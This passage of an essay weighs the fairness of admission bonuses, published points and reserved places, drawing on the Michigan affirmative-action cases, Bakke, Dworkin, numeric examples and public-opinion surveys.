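Most of the benefit of a group bonus can go to the group's better-off members. At Campinas, public-school applicants with a university-educated parent gained about twice as much in admission to the top programs as other public-school applicants. This weakens the arguments about circumstances and past wrongs, which depend on recipients having been disadvantaged. It matters less for the diversity argument. Dworkin cited Justice Stephen Breyer's example of a Black student who is rich, conservative and a graduate of Exeter, an expensive private school. Such a student may teach classmates not to rely on stereotypes.

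Under Michigan's undergraduate admissions scale, applicants could get 20 points for belonging to certain minorities or for socioeconomic disadvantage, but not both. A poor Black applicant therefore got the same 20 points as a rich Black applicant. The limit prevented double counting but ignored the difference in their circumstances. Calculating the two bonuses together would avoid double counting and still account for that difference.

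Another worry is that people will assume recipients are less able. In the normal-score example, winners from A have an average raw score of 87.6 and winners from B 78.0, a gap of nearly 10 points, compared with about 2 without the bonus. Someone who trusts the test could reasonably expect the average B winner to be weaker, but would be wrong about many individuals. About one in six B winners would have won without the bonus, and an outsider usually can't tell which ones.

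The size of this problem depends on the design of the preference and the accuracy of the scores. If the test understates group B's ability, the winners differ less in ability than in score. The philosopher Michael Philips describes ways to prefer members of a group in hiring without choosing less qualified people. In Balafoutas and Sutter's experiment, participants didn't punish winners who had benefited from a preference. Having no bonus can also create a stigma if almost nobody from a group gets in.

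Some critics object to putting any number on a person's identity. Terry Eastland and William Bennett argued that counting people by race can't lead to a society in which race doesn't matter. Justice Harry Blackmun took the opposite view in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke*, writing that "to get beyond racism, we must first take account of race".

A number isn't always demeaning, since few people think the 5 or 10 points that veterans get on federal hiring exams are insulting. Critics can answer that veterans earned their points by serving, while people don't earn their race or sex. But that objection applies to all preferences by race or sex, including those without numbers. Presentation also matters. Taking 6 points from everyone in group A selects the same people as adding 6 to everyone in group B, yet Gale and Marian rule out negative points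 because people would see them as a penalty.

### Published points or private judgment

Justice Ginsburg defended Michigan's undergraduate points as honest. Cohen, who opposed them, largely agreed with her about the facts. The undergraduate college received more than 25,000 applications a year, and he thought it couldn't compare them all without numbers. He expected universities to replace their published points with hidden ones and describe the result as individual review. Cohen concluded that universities should stop using racial preferences, while Ginsburg concluded that the Court should allow open ones. Rehnquist objected that her argument would change the Constitution to fit the universities' conduct.

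The law school's more private method seems to have had similar results. Its admissions director often checked daily reports on the racial makeup of the incoming class, and about 6% to 7% of each class was Black. Dorf (2003) points out in *The Supreme Court's Divided Rulings in the University of Michigan Affirmative Action Cases* that, under the rulings, a small fixed bonus could be illegal while a larger preference with no number attached was legal.

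Critics say that fixed points are mechanical because they treat everyone in a group alike, whatever their experiences. That is true of any fixed bonus, but selectors can add a review. Dworkin noted that Michigan's staff could reconsider decisions the points had produced. Public points also let a rejected applicant work out whether the bonus changed the result and challenge its size. Nobody can do this with an unstated preference, including one an AI model learns in training.

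Openness doesn't make an unjust preference just, and it may reduce public support for the policy. *The Affirmative Action Decisions*, a critical essay, argues that racial preferences have long survived politically only because universities concealed their size. If that is right, supporters have a practical reason for secrecy, but not a good moral one, because secrecy keeps the public from judging the policy.

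### When a bonus and a reserve select the same people

For any reserve in a pool without tied scores, some bonus selects the same people. If only the result matters, the reserve and the bonus are morally equal. Taylor similarly argues that points and quotas share a flaw because the selector chooses both by guessing what a fair result would be. Nickel (1975), in *Preferential Policies in Hiring and Admissions*, also ties the defense of quotas to the defense of preferential policies in general.

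Powell saw an important difference between a "plus" for race and a reserve. He argued that an applicant who loses to someone with a plus has still competed for that place, while a reserve closes some places to the applicant from the start. Among the ten candidates, the A candidate with 81 loses to the same person either way. With the bonus, a few more points would have been enough to win, but with two places reserved for B, the candidate could win only by beating another member of A.

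The difference between the bonus and the reserve is clearer before anyone knows the scores. Suppose the four B candidates had scored 60, 58, 55 and 50. The 6-point bonus would select none of them, while the reserve would still select two, including one who scored 23 points below the A candidate with 81. A selector who believes the scores are wrong by a known amount therefore has a reason to choose the bonus, and one who needs a certain number of people from the group has a reason to choose the reserve.

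### How the public judges preferences

Public opinion affects whether a bonus will last, though it can't show whether the bonus is fair. Support depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2013 Gallup survey of about 4,400 American adults, 58% favored affirmative action programs for racial minorities. When the same survey asked how students should be admitted, 67% chose merit alone, even if few minority students got in, and 28% chose considering race to promote diversity, even if this meant admitting some minority students who otherwise wouldn't get in. A published bonus raises the second question because it makes the trade-off explicit.

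Preferences based on social disadvantage seem to be more popular than those based on race. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of more than 10,000 American adults, about a quarter said race should be at least a minor factor in college admissions, and nearly half said the same about being the first in the family to go to college. In 2020, 57% of California voters rejected a proposal to lift the state's 1996 ban on racial preferences.

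*Justice in preferential hiring* (1991) reports studies in which participants judged invented cases where an employer preferred a candidate because of sex or ethnic origin. Both men and women considered this unfair, whichever trait the employer used. They thought it more unfair when the rejected candidate was much better qualified than the person chosen. This suggests that people would object less to a small bonus than to a reserve that creates a large gap between cut-offs, although the studies didn't compare the two directly.
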